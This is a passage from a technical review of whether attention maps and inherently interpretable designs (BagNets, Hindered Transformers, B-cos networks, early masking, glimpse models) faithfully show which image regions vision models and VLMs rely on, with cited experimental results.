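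Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between changing the weights and changing the input. If both patches in the earlier example have a value of 1, every pair of weights gives a mixture of 1, so shuffling the weights has no effect. But if the weights stay fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, replacing the first patch with content of value 0 lowers the mixture to 0.1, while replacing the second lowers it only to 0.9. The weights correctly show which patch matters more, even though the model would give the same output with other weights. A test of whether a map shows reliance on image regions therefore has to change the image rather than shuffle the weights.

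### Tokens that collect attention

Some of the brightest spots on an image model's attention maps have little to do with the object. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied patch tokens with unusually large vectors, which appear in large vision transformers and often lie on uninformative background. These artefact tokens contained less information about their own patch than other tokens did, and more about the whole image. The researchers concluded that the network was reusing dispensable patches as storage.

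To fix this, they gave the network a few extra learned tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. Networks trained with registers stored the global information in them, and their attention maps became much cleaner. Without registers, a bright spot on an empty patch of sky may mean that the network is using information gathered from the whole picture and stored at that position. If so, painting over the sky would not test the evidence the network relied on.

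VLMs have a related problem that seems to come from their language models. Language models often put much of their attention on a token with little relevant content, such as the first one in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Because a head's attention weights have to sum to 1, a sink gives the head somewhere to put weight it doesn't need. In VLMs, a few image tokens also receive a large share of the attention, whatever the question is.

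In October 2026, Zhang, Martin and colleagues traced these visual sinks to the sink in the text (*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*). They tested ten VLMs on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs, with a box around each target. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times what it would get if all image tokens shared attention equally. In seven of the models, sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

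The language model largely determined whether a VLM had visual sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image backbone but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two releases may also differ in other ways, so editing the keys provides more convincing evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of visual sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. Removing this direction from the keys eliminated attention to the visual sinks, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. Copying the text sink's key into eight random image tokens gave those tokens 91% to 97% of the image attention.

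The researchers then edited the sinks' keys throughout four models that had strong sinks and ordinary attention in every layer. The attention that the sinks lost went back to the text sink, and attention on the target did not change. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. In the strongest layer, the sinks had received 29% to 77% of the image attention but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output's magnitude, because their values were small. These sinks are a real instance of the background patch in the two-patch example. The edit had little effect on the models' outputs because the weight moved to another token that also contributes very little.

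The attention maps changed sharply, however. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention was never inside the target box. Afterwards it was inside for 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. Because the models behaved almost the same despite this change, the raw share of attention can't be read as a measure of reliance. The target boxes mark where the answer is in the image, whether or not the model uses that area, so they can't establish Zhang and colleagues' further claim that the cleaned map records where the model looks.

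Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers only attend to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens take over its role. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted within range, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text. Gemma's image sinks have values of ordinary size, and editing them changed the output noticeably. Someone reading an attention map from an unfamiliar VLM therefore can't assume that a sink is safe to delete.

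### Sharp attention and correct answers

Users may also take concentrated attention as a sign that an answer is reliable. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Their 3,090 items consisted of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was present, 90 open-ended prompts and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. For each answer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, kept the patches with the most attention and counted how many separate clusters these formed.

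The correlation between the number of clusters and the correctness of the answer was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). The correlation for a measure of how widely the attention was spread was also close to zero, at −0.012. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations from the same items, and the two papers share most of their authors, so they count as one piece of evidence.

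Attention did contain some information about correctness. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.725, but a probe on a single layer's internal features reached 0.956. A person could not tell whether an answer was right from the sharpness of the attention heat map.

The same researchers found that attention mattered for the answers. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Determining how much of this loss depends on the choice of patches requires a comparison with masking 30% at random.

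These findings don't conflict, because predicting correctness and showing reliance are different tasks. Suppose an X-ray model relies entirely on chest drains to diagnose collapsed lungs. A faithful map highlights the drain both in a patient with a collapsed lung, where the model is right, and in a patient whose lung has healed, where it is wrong. If the two maps are equally sharp, sharpness doesn't predict correctness, even though both maps are faithful. Conversely, a measure can predict correctness without identifying any image region. The best behavioural predictor that Mann and colleagues found was how often ten sampled answers agreed, which had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness.

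Their measures also don't account for where the attention falls. Attention counts as focused even if it clusters tightly on the wrong object, and as scattered if it is split between two dogs that the question asks about. So the near-zero correlation is strong evidence against trusting an answer because its attention map looks sharp, but it doesn't show whether attention maps highlight the regions the model relies on.

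### Removing the patches with the most attention

A deletion test with a random control addresses that question more directly. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports such a test of a new mapping method and several older ones on Qwen3-VL-4B. The new method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows each band to the model on its own. For each band, the model is asked whether the thing in question is there, and the method records the probability of "yes". The score of each cell in an 8 by 8 grid is the product of the probabilities for its row and column.

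To test the maps, the researchers greyed out the eight highest-scoring cells and re-asked questions the model had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions about objects and their relations.

| Cells replaced according to | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
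| Gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, the best attention layer clearly beat chance but was far behind the methods that measure the model's output. On GQA, none of the three maps based purely on attention beat the random choice. Adding gradients made a large difference on both datasets, as expected if the weights alone leave out most of what determines a contribution.

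The comparison puts attention at some disadvantage. The researchers chose the "best" layer by how well it located described objects in other photographs, so another layer might have done better on this test. They also attribute attention's poor results to sinks, which remained in the maps. When Zhang and colleagues cleaned the maps of Qwen3-VL-4B, the peak fell inside the target box for 41% of V\* images, up from none. Cleaned maps might therefore pass the deletion test more often.

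*AnswerMap* scores each band by showing it alone, so the scores measure sufficiency, and only for the answer "yes, it is here" rather than for the answer to the original question. The deletion test checks whether the highest-scoring regions are necessary. On TextVQA, sufficient regions are often also necessary, presumably because the relevant writing tends to appear once. If two signs showed the same word, either would be sufficient, so neither would be necessary, as with the two dogs. The method can also highlight empty cells. If the relevant objects are at the top left and the bottom right, the top-right cell gets a high score too, because its row and its column each contain one of them.

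### When attention does find the evidence

Other studies suggest that some layers and heads locate relevant parts of an image well. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with regions that people had marked as evidence for answers to questions about documents and photographs. Deeper layers gave these regions more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. Attention from the best tenth of the layers, with isolated peaks filtered out, separated marked patches from unmarked ones with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.85, compared with 0.57 to 0.76 when averaged over all layers.

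They interpret this as models perceiving the evidence but failing to use it. The wrong answers fit that reading, but they also show why attention to a region is weak evidence that the model relied on it. If a model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still give an answer that the line contradicts, the attention map doesn't show what produced the answer.

Liu and colleagues then used the maps to darken the rest of the image, which raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. However, the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used attention from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, and they gained an average of 5.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the four that used their own attention. The maps evidently help find relevant regions, but the benefit doesn't depend on whether they describe the model that gives the answer.

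Dallain and colleagues tested DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They revealed each image in small squares, starting where the class token's attention in the last layer was highest. A classifier built on DINO's features became accurate after far fewer squares than when the squares were placed at random, even though the attention-guided squares overlapped more and usually revealed less of the image. Using attention maps from the first layer to place the squares worked worse than random placement, and maps from later layers worked progressively better.

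The researchers also gave a ResNet-50 only one crop from each photograph, covering about 2% of the image. It classified the crops selected by DINO's attention more accurately than random crops, central crops, and crops chosen by two programs that predict where people look. The ResNet has no access to DINO's attention, so its success can't depend on how DINO makes decisions. The result shows that the selected regions are informative about the class, which is a property of the photographs. DINO may well rely on those regions too, but the experiment would have given the same result if it didn't.

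Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, provide causal evidence that VLMs rely on particular attention heads to locate objects. They asked eleven VLMs to draw a box around a described object and ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to the correct region while the model was producing the box. Disabling the top 20 heads, about 2% of the total, reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. The models still produced boxes in the right format, but in the wrong places. Disabling 20 random heads had little effect.

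High attention to the right region therefore identified heads that the models needed for this task. The small number of useful heads also helps explain why averaged maps did poorly, since 20 heads have little influence on an average over roughly a thousand. But Park and colleagues disabled heads and left the image intact, so they tested the model's reliance on those heads rather than on a region. Their ranking also requires knowing the correct region in advance, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know. And a head that finds described objects may not be the one that detects a chest drain.

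Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) did alter the image in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. Their model, DLR, adds a small module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. At each reasoning step, the module attends to the image and passes the resulting vectors to the language model. The researchers masked the regions the module attended to most and, as a control, the same number of random regions. Accuracy on V\* fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when they masked the attended regions, but only to 77.7% when they masked random ones.

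This is good evidence that the module's maps find regions the whole system needs. It doesn't show that information from those regions reached the answer through the module, because masking also hides them from the rest of the model. On questions about small objects, a separate object detector could probably find equally important regions. The module was also rewarded during training for matching another model's attention map whenever the answer was correct, so its weights had a different purpose from those of ordinary attention heads. The result is a reason to trust this module's maps on this kind of question, but other attention maps would have to pass the same test before they earned the same trust.

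## Can a decision be written as a sum of contributions from image regions?

A map drawn from a finished model has to pass tests before anyone can trust it. An alternative is to restrict the model beforehand so that its output is a sum with one term for each region, which makes the terms part of the model's own calculation. Many ordinary convolutional networks already compute class scores as sums over positions, because they average their last features before classifying. But each feature can depend on most of the image, so the term for one position may reflect evidence from elsewhere.

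### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge solved this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019) by keeping receptive fields small. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines features at a single position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. Each feature in the last layer is computed from an image patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The name refers to "bag-of-features" models, older classifiers that counted local patterns and ignored their arrangement.

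A BagNet classifies an image in three steps:

1. It turns each patch into 2,048 features, using nothing outside the patch.
2. A linear layer turns these features into a score for every class.
3. The network averages each class's scores over all patches and converts the averages into confidences.

A standard network averages the features first and applies the linear layer afterwards. Both orders give the same result because both operations are linear. If $h_p$ is the feature vector of patch $p$, $N$ is the number of patches, and $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and constants, then

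$$W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_p\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \big(W h_p + b\big) .$$

The terms on the right form one heat map per class, and the average of each map is exactly the class score.

Suppose an X-ray has three patches and the network computes two features, $t$ for tubes and $n$ for normal tissue. The score for "collapsed lung" is $3t + n$ and the score for "no collapse" is $2n$.

| Patch | $t$ | $n$ | "Collapsed lung" | "No collapse" | Difference |
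|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Lung edge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Heart | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

Applying the classifier to the average features gives $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 = 3$ and $2 \times 1 = 2$, the same as averaging the patch scores. The network outputs "collapsed lung" with 73% confidence, and the drain is the only patch that favours this answer. A map for "collapsed lung" alone would be misleading, because the heart is brighter on it than the lung edge even though the heart counts more strongly for the other class. To see why the network chose one class over another, a person has to look at the difference between their maps.

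Changing one patch does not affect the scores of the others. If a researcher replaces the drain with content for which both features are 0, the class scores become 1 and 2, and the answer changes to "no collapse". In general, the change in a class score is the difference between the old and new patch scores, divided by $N$. This change still depends on the replacement, but once that is fixed, occlusion and Shapley values agree. A BagNet that detects two dogs gives each its own contribution, and removing either one lowers the score. The label can still stay the same if the other dog's contribution is enough to outweigh everything else.

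In a real BagNet, neighbouring patches overlap, so changing one pixel can alter several patch scores. The effects of separate changes add up exactly only if the changes are more than a patch width apart.

In 2019, it was surprising that such a restricted network could classify so well. With patches of 17 pixels, the correct ImageNet class was among the network's top five for 80.5% of images, about as often as for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. With patches of 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%. Earlier bag-of-features models had reached at most about 75%. However, BagNets processed only about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

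High accuracy from small patches shows that ImageNet rarely requires anything larger. Other networks could still work differently, so Brendel and Bethge tested whether the effects of masking separate regions also add up in ordinary networks. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, regions more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so a sum over small patches describes those networks less well.

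### Patch sums in a transformer

Self-attention mixes information between patches from the first layer on, so a transformer needs different restrictions. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, introduce the Hindered Transformer, or HiT. Its patch tokens never read from one another. Only the class token reads from them, once in every layer, and it skips the small non-linear network that normally processes each token after attention. The class token therefore only accumulates what it reads:

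$$z = c + \sum_{\ell} \sum_j a_j^{(\ell)} u_j^{(\ell)} .$$

Here $u_j^{(\ell)}$ is a vector that layer $\ell$ computes from patch $j$ and its position, $a_j^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight, and $c$ is the same for every image. If a layer has several attention heads, each head adds its own terms. A linear classifier turns every term into class scores, and a patch's value on the map is the sum of its terms' scores over all layers.

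Although the vectors $u_j^{(\ell)}$ are local, their weights are not, because they must sum to 1 over the patches and, from the second layer on, also depend on what the class token has already gathered from the whole image. Changing one patch can therefore change the contributions of all the others, as removing the background token did in the earlier attention example. HiT's map divides the score of a given image exactly among its regions, but unlike a BagNet's patch scores, it can't be used to predict what would happen if a region were different.

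The contributions nevertheless ranked patches well in removal tests. Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT's built-in map with attention rollout and Grad-CAM on the same network, filling removed areas with zeros. For a version without pooling (explained below), the area under the insertion curve on ImageNet was 0.65 with the built-in map, 0.39 with rollout and 0.36 with Grad-CAM. The deletion areas, where smaller is better, were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.15 in the same order. They also report that the map's centre of mass fell inside the annotated box for 93.4% of bird photographs. This is evidence only that the map is plausible, and a map with one bright spot on each side of the bird could also pass this check.

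The restrictions cost a lot of accuracy, measured here as the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

| Model | ImageNet | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B, an ordinary vision transformer | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| HiT-B | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| HiT-B without pooling | 71.5% | 76.3% |

The standard HiT averages each block of 2 by 2 tokens at two points in the network, so a token that starts as a patch 8 pixels wide ends up covering a region 32 pixels wide. The map splits a merged token's contribution equally among its patches, so for the later layers it is exact only for whole blocks. In a smaller HiT, replacing the averaging with 3 by 3 convolutions raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but these convolutions also mix neighbouring tokens. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from preventing patches from exchanging information, which is the restriction that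 makes the map readable.

### B-cos networks

The networks in *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) can mix information across the whole image, but for each image the output is exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values.

An ordinary ReLU network's decision can almost be written as such a sum. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. But the weights are usually hard to interpret, and the constant can account for much of the decision. B-cos networks remove the constants and change the basic unit so that training pushes its weights towards patterns in the images.

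An ordinary unit multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight vector $w$, which gives $\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos(x,w)$, where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A B-cos unit scales the weight vector to length 1 and raises the cosine to a power $B$, keeping its sign:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x \rVert\, |\cos(x,w)|^{B}\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big) .$$

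If $x$ has length 10 and the cosine is 0.5, a linear unit with weights of length 1 outputs 5, while a B-cos unit with $B=2$ outputs 2.5. At a cosine of 0.1 the outputs are 1 and 0.1, and at a cosine of 1 both are 10. A B-cos unit can therefore produce a large output only if its weights resemble its input. Training rewards large scores for the correct class, so the weights come to resemble patterns typical of that class.

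With $\hat{w}$ for the scaled weights, the same formula can be written as $\hat{w}^\top x \, |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$. For a particular input, the last factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all layers together gives a single matrix $W(x)$, and

$$f(x) = W(x)\, x .$$

A pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times its weight for that class, and the contributions add up to the score. The networks also receive $1-r$ for each colour value $r$, so black pixels can contribute too, unlike in integrated gradients with a black baseline.

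Böhle and colleagues call $W(x)$ a faithful summary of the model's computations. It does summarize the arithmetic for one image, but the contributions may not match what the model relies on, because $W(x)$ changes with the image. For example, suppose a single unit has $B=2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and inputs $(3, 4)$. The input vector has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$. The sum assigns 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second. But changing the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the unit relies on the second input even though its contribution is 0.

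B-cos maps therefore need testing, like any other map. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested them on grids of pictures by measuring the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct picture. The grids had nine pictures for convolutional networks and four for transformers, so a uniform map would score 11% and 25%.

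| B-cos version of | ImageNet accuracy | Change from ordinary version (points) | Localisation | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 11% |
| DenseNet-161 (convolutional) | 76.6% | −0.5 | 93.4% | 11% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% | 11% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (convolutional), longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 11% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 25% |
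| Vision transformer, base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% | 25% |
| The same with four convolutional layers in front | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% | 25% |

Integrated gradients scored about 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57.5% on the B-cos version, so changing the model improved even a general-purpose mapping method. The built-in map scored higher still. However, the grids contained only pictures that the models had classified correctly and with high confidence. For the transformers, the researchers also ran the model separately on overlapping windows of the grid, because the whole grid would have been too unlike its training images. The transformers' localisation scores are therefore not comparable with those of the other models.

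The transformers' sums are also incomplete because the pixel contributions leave out the effect of the tokens' position information. Böhle and colleagues found that this omission didn't make the maps worse in their tests.

The exponent $B$ controls a trade-off between accuracy and localisation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, raising it from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. The 2022 implementation also took up to 60% more computing time than ordinary networks of the same size.

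Jeanneret and colleagues' 2025 comparison lists nearly the same ImageNet accuracy for the base-sized B-cos transformer (74.4%) and HiT (75.0%). HiT did better on insertion and deletion curves rescaled to make different models comparable. The rescaled curves still depend partly on how each network reacts to half-erased images, so HiT's better result is weaker evidence than their comparison of several maps on one network.

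### Exact scores can still be hard to read

A patch score shows how much a patch contributed to the decision, but not which of its properties mattered. When Brendel and Bethge collected the patches with the highest scores for "tench", a large fish, many showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people often photograph the fish while holding it up. A heat map of one such photograph would highlight a spot on or beside the fish, which looks reasonable. The shortcut became obvious only when the researchers compared top patches from many photographs. Even then, a person has to guess whether the shape of the fingers, the colour of the skin or the green background produced the score. BagNets make such a guess easy to check, because one can recolour the patch and score it again on its own. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that HiT's maps also show where the evidence was but not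 which features the network used.

Exact maps can also show behaviour that people find confusing. Some B-cos networks learned to give every class a large positive contribution from the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Their maps accurately highlighted the border in many images, but this made the object hard to see. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again, because the border contributed about the same amount to every class. Böhle and colleagues later prevented the behaviour by training networks with different target values.

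Viewers tend to look for the brightest spot on the map, which can mislead them because a sum depends on area as well as brightness. Suppose an X-ray has 100 patches. One shows the edge of a collapsed lung and favours "collapsed lung" by 6, while each of the other 99 favours "no collapse" by 0.1. The total favours "no collapse" by 3.9, despite the brightest patch. Brendel and Bethge's results suggest that area matters a great deal in practice. When they replaced every patch score in a BagNet with 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, the best thresholds kept top-five accuracy within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original.

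A sum over independent patches also can't represent how the patches are arranged, so the map can't show information that depends on the arrangement. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

Tree bark may be such a case. In *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images*, Côté (2026) trained networks to recognise 20 species from 23,271 photographs of trunks. The network processes each patch separately, combines the patch features using learned attention weights, and applies a linear classifier. Accuracy peaked at 94.9% with patches 512 pixels wide.

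At that size the attention was almost uniform. By an entropy-based measure, the network effectively used 99.0% of the patches, and replacing the learned weights with equal ones changed accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Côté also examined maps from a model with smaller patches and much more concentrated attention, but the brighter patches formed no consistent pattern that matched features of the bark. Côté concludes that the maps have little interpretive value and suggests the design is responsible, because people recognise bark partly by ridges, plates and rows of pores that extend beyond a single patch.

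Another possible explanation is that the uniform maps are accurate, because the photographs show little except trunk and nearly every patch is informative. The maps show only attention weights. Multiplying each weight by the patch's class score would give the patch's actual contribution, which could vary more. A network that classified whole photographs did worse (91.9%), but the photographs were first shrunk to 224 pixels, which blurs the fine texture, so the result doesn't show whether large-scale structure would help. Whichever explanation is right, a forester who wants to know why the model chose red maple over sugar maple learns almost nothing from the attention map.

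### Finding shortcuts in other models

A BagNet that is never deployed can still suggest which parts of an image another network relies on. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a map ranked highest and measured how confident several ordinary networks remained. A ResNet-50's average confidence fell to 0.26 with the map from a 17-pixel BagNet, and only to 0.38 with the best of four attribution methods that had full access to the ResNet. The two networks had probably learned many of the same local cues. But the BagNet map would be the same whichever network it was meant to explain, so it can't establish what another network relies on.

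In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) turned this into a search method for models whose internals an auditor can't inspect. They trained a ResNet-50, the model under audit, to decide whether street scenes contained a car. They then trained a BagNet with 17-pixel patches on the same task, and it was almost as accurate (97.0%, against 97.5% for the ResNet-50).

The researchers looked for patches that had a "car" score in the top 1% but contained no part of a car, according to the dataset's outlines. These included rubbish bins and a kerb, and many contained strong edges. To test whether the ResNet shared a shortcut, they copied the suspicious patch in each car-free picture to many other positions in that picture and counted how often the ResNet's answer became wrong. They report that the patches significantly influenced the ResNet.

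Unlike the planted-cue tests, this search doesn't require the auditor to suspect a particular cue in advance, but it does need the training data and outlines of the real objects. It also misses shortcuts that lie on the object itself, such as a manufacturer's badge, and cues too large or too spread out for a 17-pixel patch. It might detect a chest drain from a short piece of tube, but a patient's position on an X-ray would be much harder to find.

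## What changes when the model sees only selected regions?

BagNets and HiT restrict how a network combines information from different patches. Another approach lets the network combine information freely but limits what it receives. The model selects some regions of the image and discards the rest before it decides. The selection then shows which regions the decision could have used, because content outside it can't enter the later computation. Whether this guarantee holds depends on the stage at which the model applies the mask.

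### Late and early masking

Let $s$ be a mask that is 1 for selected positions and 0 elsewhere, $h$ the backbone and $g$ the head. There are two places to apply the mask:

$$\text{late: } y = g\big(h(x) \odot s\big), \qquad \text{early: } y = g\big(h(x \odot s)\big) .$$

Late masking runs the backbone on the whole image and then sets the features at unselected positions to zero. By then, the selected features may already contain information from elsewhere in the image. In the earlier two-layer attention example, the right-hand token was 0.4 left-hand patch and 0.6 right-hand patch after the first layer, so a late mask that keeps only that token also keeps the left-hand patch's contribution.

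Early masking removes the unselected regions before the backbone mixes anything. In a vision transformer, this means adding a mask $M$ to the attention scores in every layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens. $M$ adds 0 to the score between two selected tokens and $-\infty$ to every score that involves an unselected one. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, an unselected token gets a weight of exactly 0. If a token attends to three patches with weights of 1/3 each, masking one patch changes the weights to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The mask has to be binary, because a patch with a weight of 0.01 still contributes.

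*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of masking on photographs of 200 bird species. The masks came from a separate network trained on outlines drawn by people. The researchers trained the classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on birds of the same species pasted onto new backgrounds. In the table, "frozen" means they trained only the final layer.

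| Accuracy on new backgrounds | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (convolutional), frozen | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ConvNeXt, all layers trained | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| Vision transformer, all layers trained | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

With the frozen convolutional network, late masking gave most of the benefit of early masking, which suggests that each feature still mainly described its own position. Late masking gave no benefit with the frozen transformer. Training all layers of the convolutional network widened the gap between late and early masking, presumably because the network learned to carry useful background information into the features at the bird's positions. In a smaller ConvNeXt, accuracy was 77.2% when the mask was applied after the last stage, 81.2% when it was applied one stage earlier,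 and 88.0% when it was applied to the image itself.

### Glimpse models

Glimpse models learn where to look, whereas the bird classifiers relied on another network to find the bird. In the best-known early design, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2014, a network receives one small crop of the image, updates an internal state and chooses the position of the next crop. After a few crops it outputs a class. Choosing a position is a discrete step, so ordinary gradient training doesn't work for it. The network instead learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

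*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) is a recent version. At each step, EVA receives a sharp crop and a coarser view of the surroundings. One part of the network chooses where to crop next, and another accumulates evidence for the class. EVA draws the next position from a bell curve that widens when the prediction error has recently changed, so it explores more when it is uncertain. A gate controls how much new evidence reaches the part that classifies.

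The researchers trained EVA on class labels alone, then compared its sequence of positions with recordings of people's eye movements as they viewed the same small photographs. Their similarity score combines several measures and corrects for the tendency of both people and models to favor the middle of an image.

| Model | Accuracy | Similarity to human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 design | 62.3% | −0.041 |
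| EVA without its convolutional feature extractor | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| EVA with only the feature extractor added | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA-Mobile (pretrained feature extractor) | 76.1% | 0.080 |

Pan and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", where better feature extraction raises accuracy but makes scanning less human-like. EVA-Mobile fits this pattern, giving up 3.6 points of accuracy for more human-like scanning. But the full EVA beats the version with only the feature extractor on both measures, so accuracy and human-like scanning don't always conflict.

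Human-like scanning makes the record of glimpses plausible, but the record is faithful because the classifier receives only the crops and the coarse views, and because the position of each glimpse depends only on what the model has already received and a random draw. A person who looks only at the sharp crops could therefore miss evidence from the coarse views.

The restriction lowers accuracy on larger photographs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, EVA-Mobile reached 71.9%, against 80.4% for a pretrained MobileNet that processed the full image with a quarter of the computation. Saccader, a glimpse model from 2019, reached 75.9%, but it runs a convolutional network over the whole image before selecting positions, so its choice of positions can depend on content outside the selected regions.

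### Leakage between the parts of an object

Keeping out the background doesn't show which part of the object a model relied on. Many models described as reasoning about parts use late masking, with one attention map for the beak, another for the wing and so on. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, from the same research group as the bird experiments, tests whether the features each map selects describe that part. Metonymy means using one thing to stand for another, as when "the crown" means the monarchy. Here, the features of one part stand for the whole animal.

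The test uses photographs with labels for local attributes, such as the colour of a bird's bill. An automatic method divides each object into parts, and the researchers extract one feature vector per part. For each part, they then train a linear classifier to predict all the attributes, including those of other parts. If the features are local, the head's vector should predict bill colour much better than the wing's vector does. Part specificity measures the difference:

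$$\mathrm{PS} = \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{matching parts}} - \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{other parts}} ,$$

averaged over the regions of the object. The mAP, or mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier ranks images with an attribute above those without it. If the head's vector scored 0.50 on bill attributes and the other parts averaged 0.48, the part specificity for the head would be 0.02.

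A low value doesn't prove leakage, because a bird's wing may predict the colour of its head. The researchers therefore repeat the test with early masking, which gives each part its own class token and lets that token read only from that part's patches. Real correlations between parts remain, but the network can no longer mix their content. The difference between the two results measures the leakage.

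| Part specificity | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE (trained to reconstruct hidden patches) | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part was almost as informative as the right one in every model. Early masking widened this gap, much more for faces than for birds. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average gap rose from 0.027 to 0.056 for birds and from 0.036 to 0.260 for faces. The increase was probably larger for faces because smiling and wearing a hat are less closely related than the colours of a bird's head and wing.

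These classifiers are probes, so they show what information the features contain, not what a finished model would use. Their results still undermine the usual reading of a part-based attention map. If the features under the "head" map also describe the wing, the model may be relying on the wing even when the map highlights the head.

A disease can appear in different places on a chest X-ray, so the researchers can't match parts to labels in advance. They find the part whose features most strongly predict a finding and check whether it overlaps the area that radiologists outlined. For RAD-DINO, a version of DINO for chest X-rays, the share of overlaps averaged 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. For collapsed lungs, it rose from 0.40 to 0.90, but this large increase may come from as few as ten images, since all the published shares for collapsed lung are multiples of 0.1. For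 lung lesions, the share fell from 0.43 to 0.36.

### Training the mask together with the model

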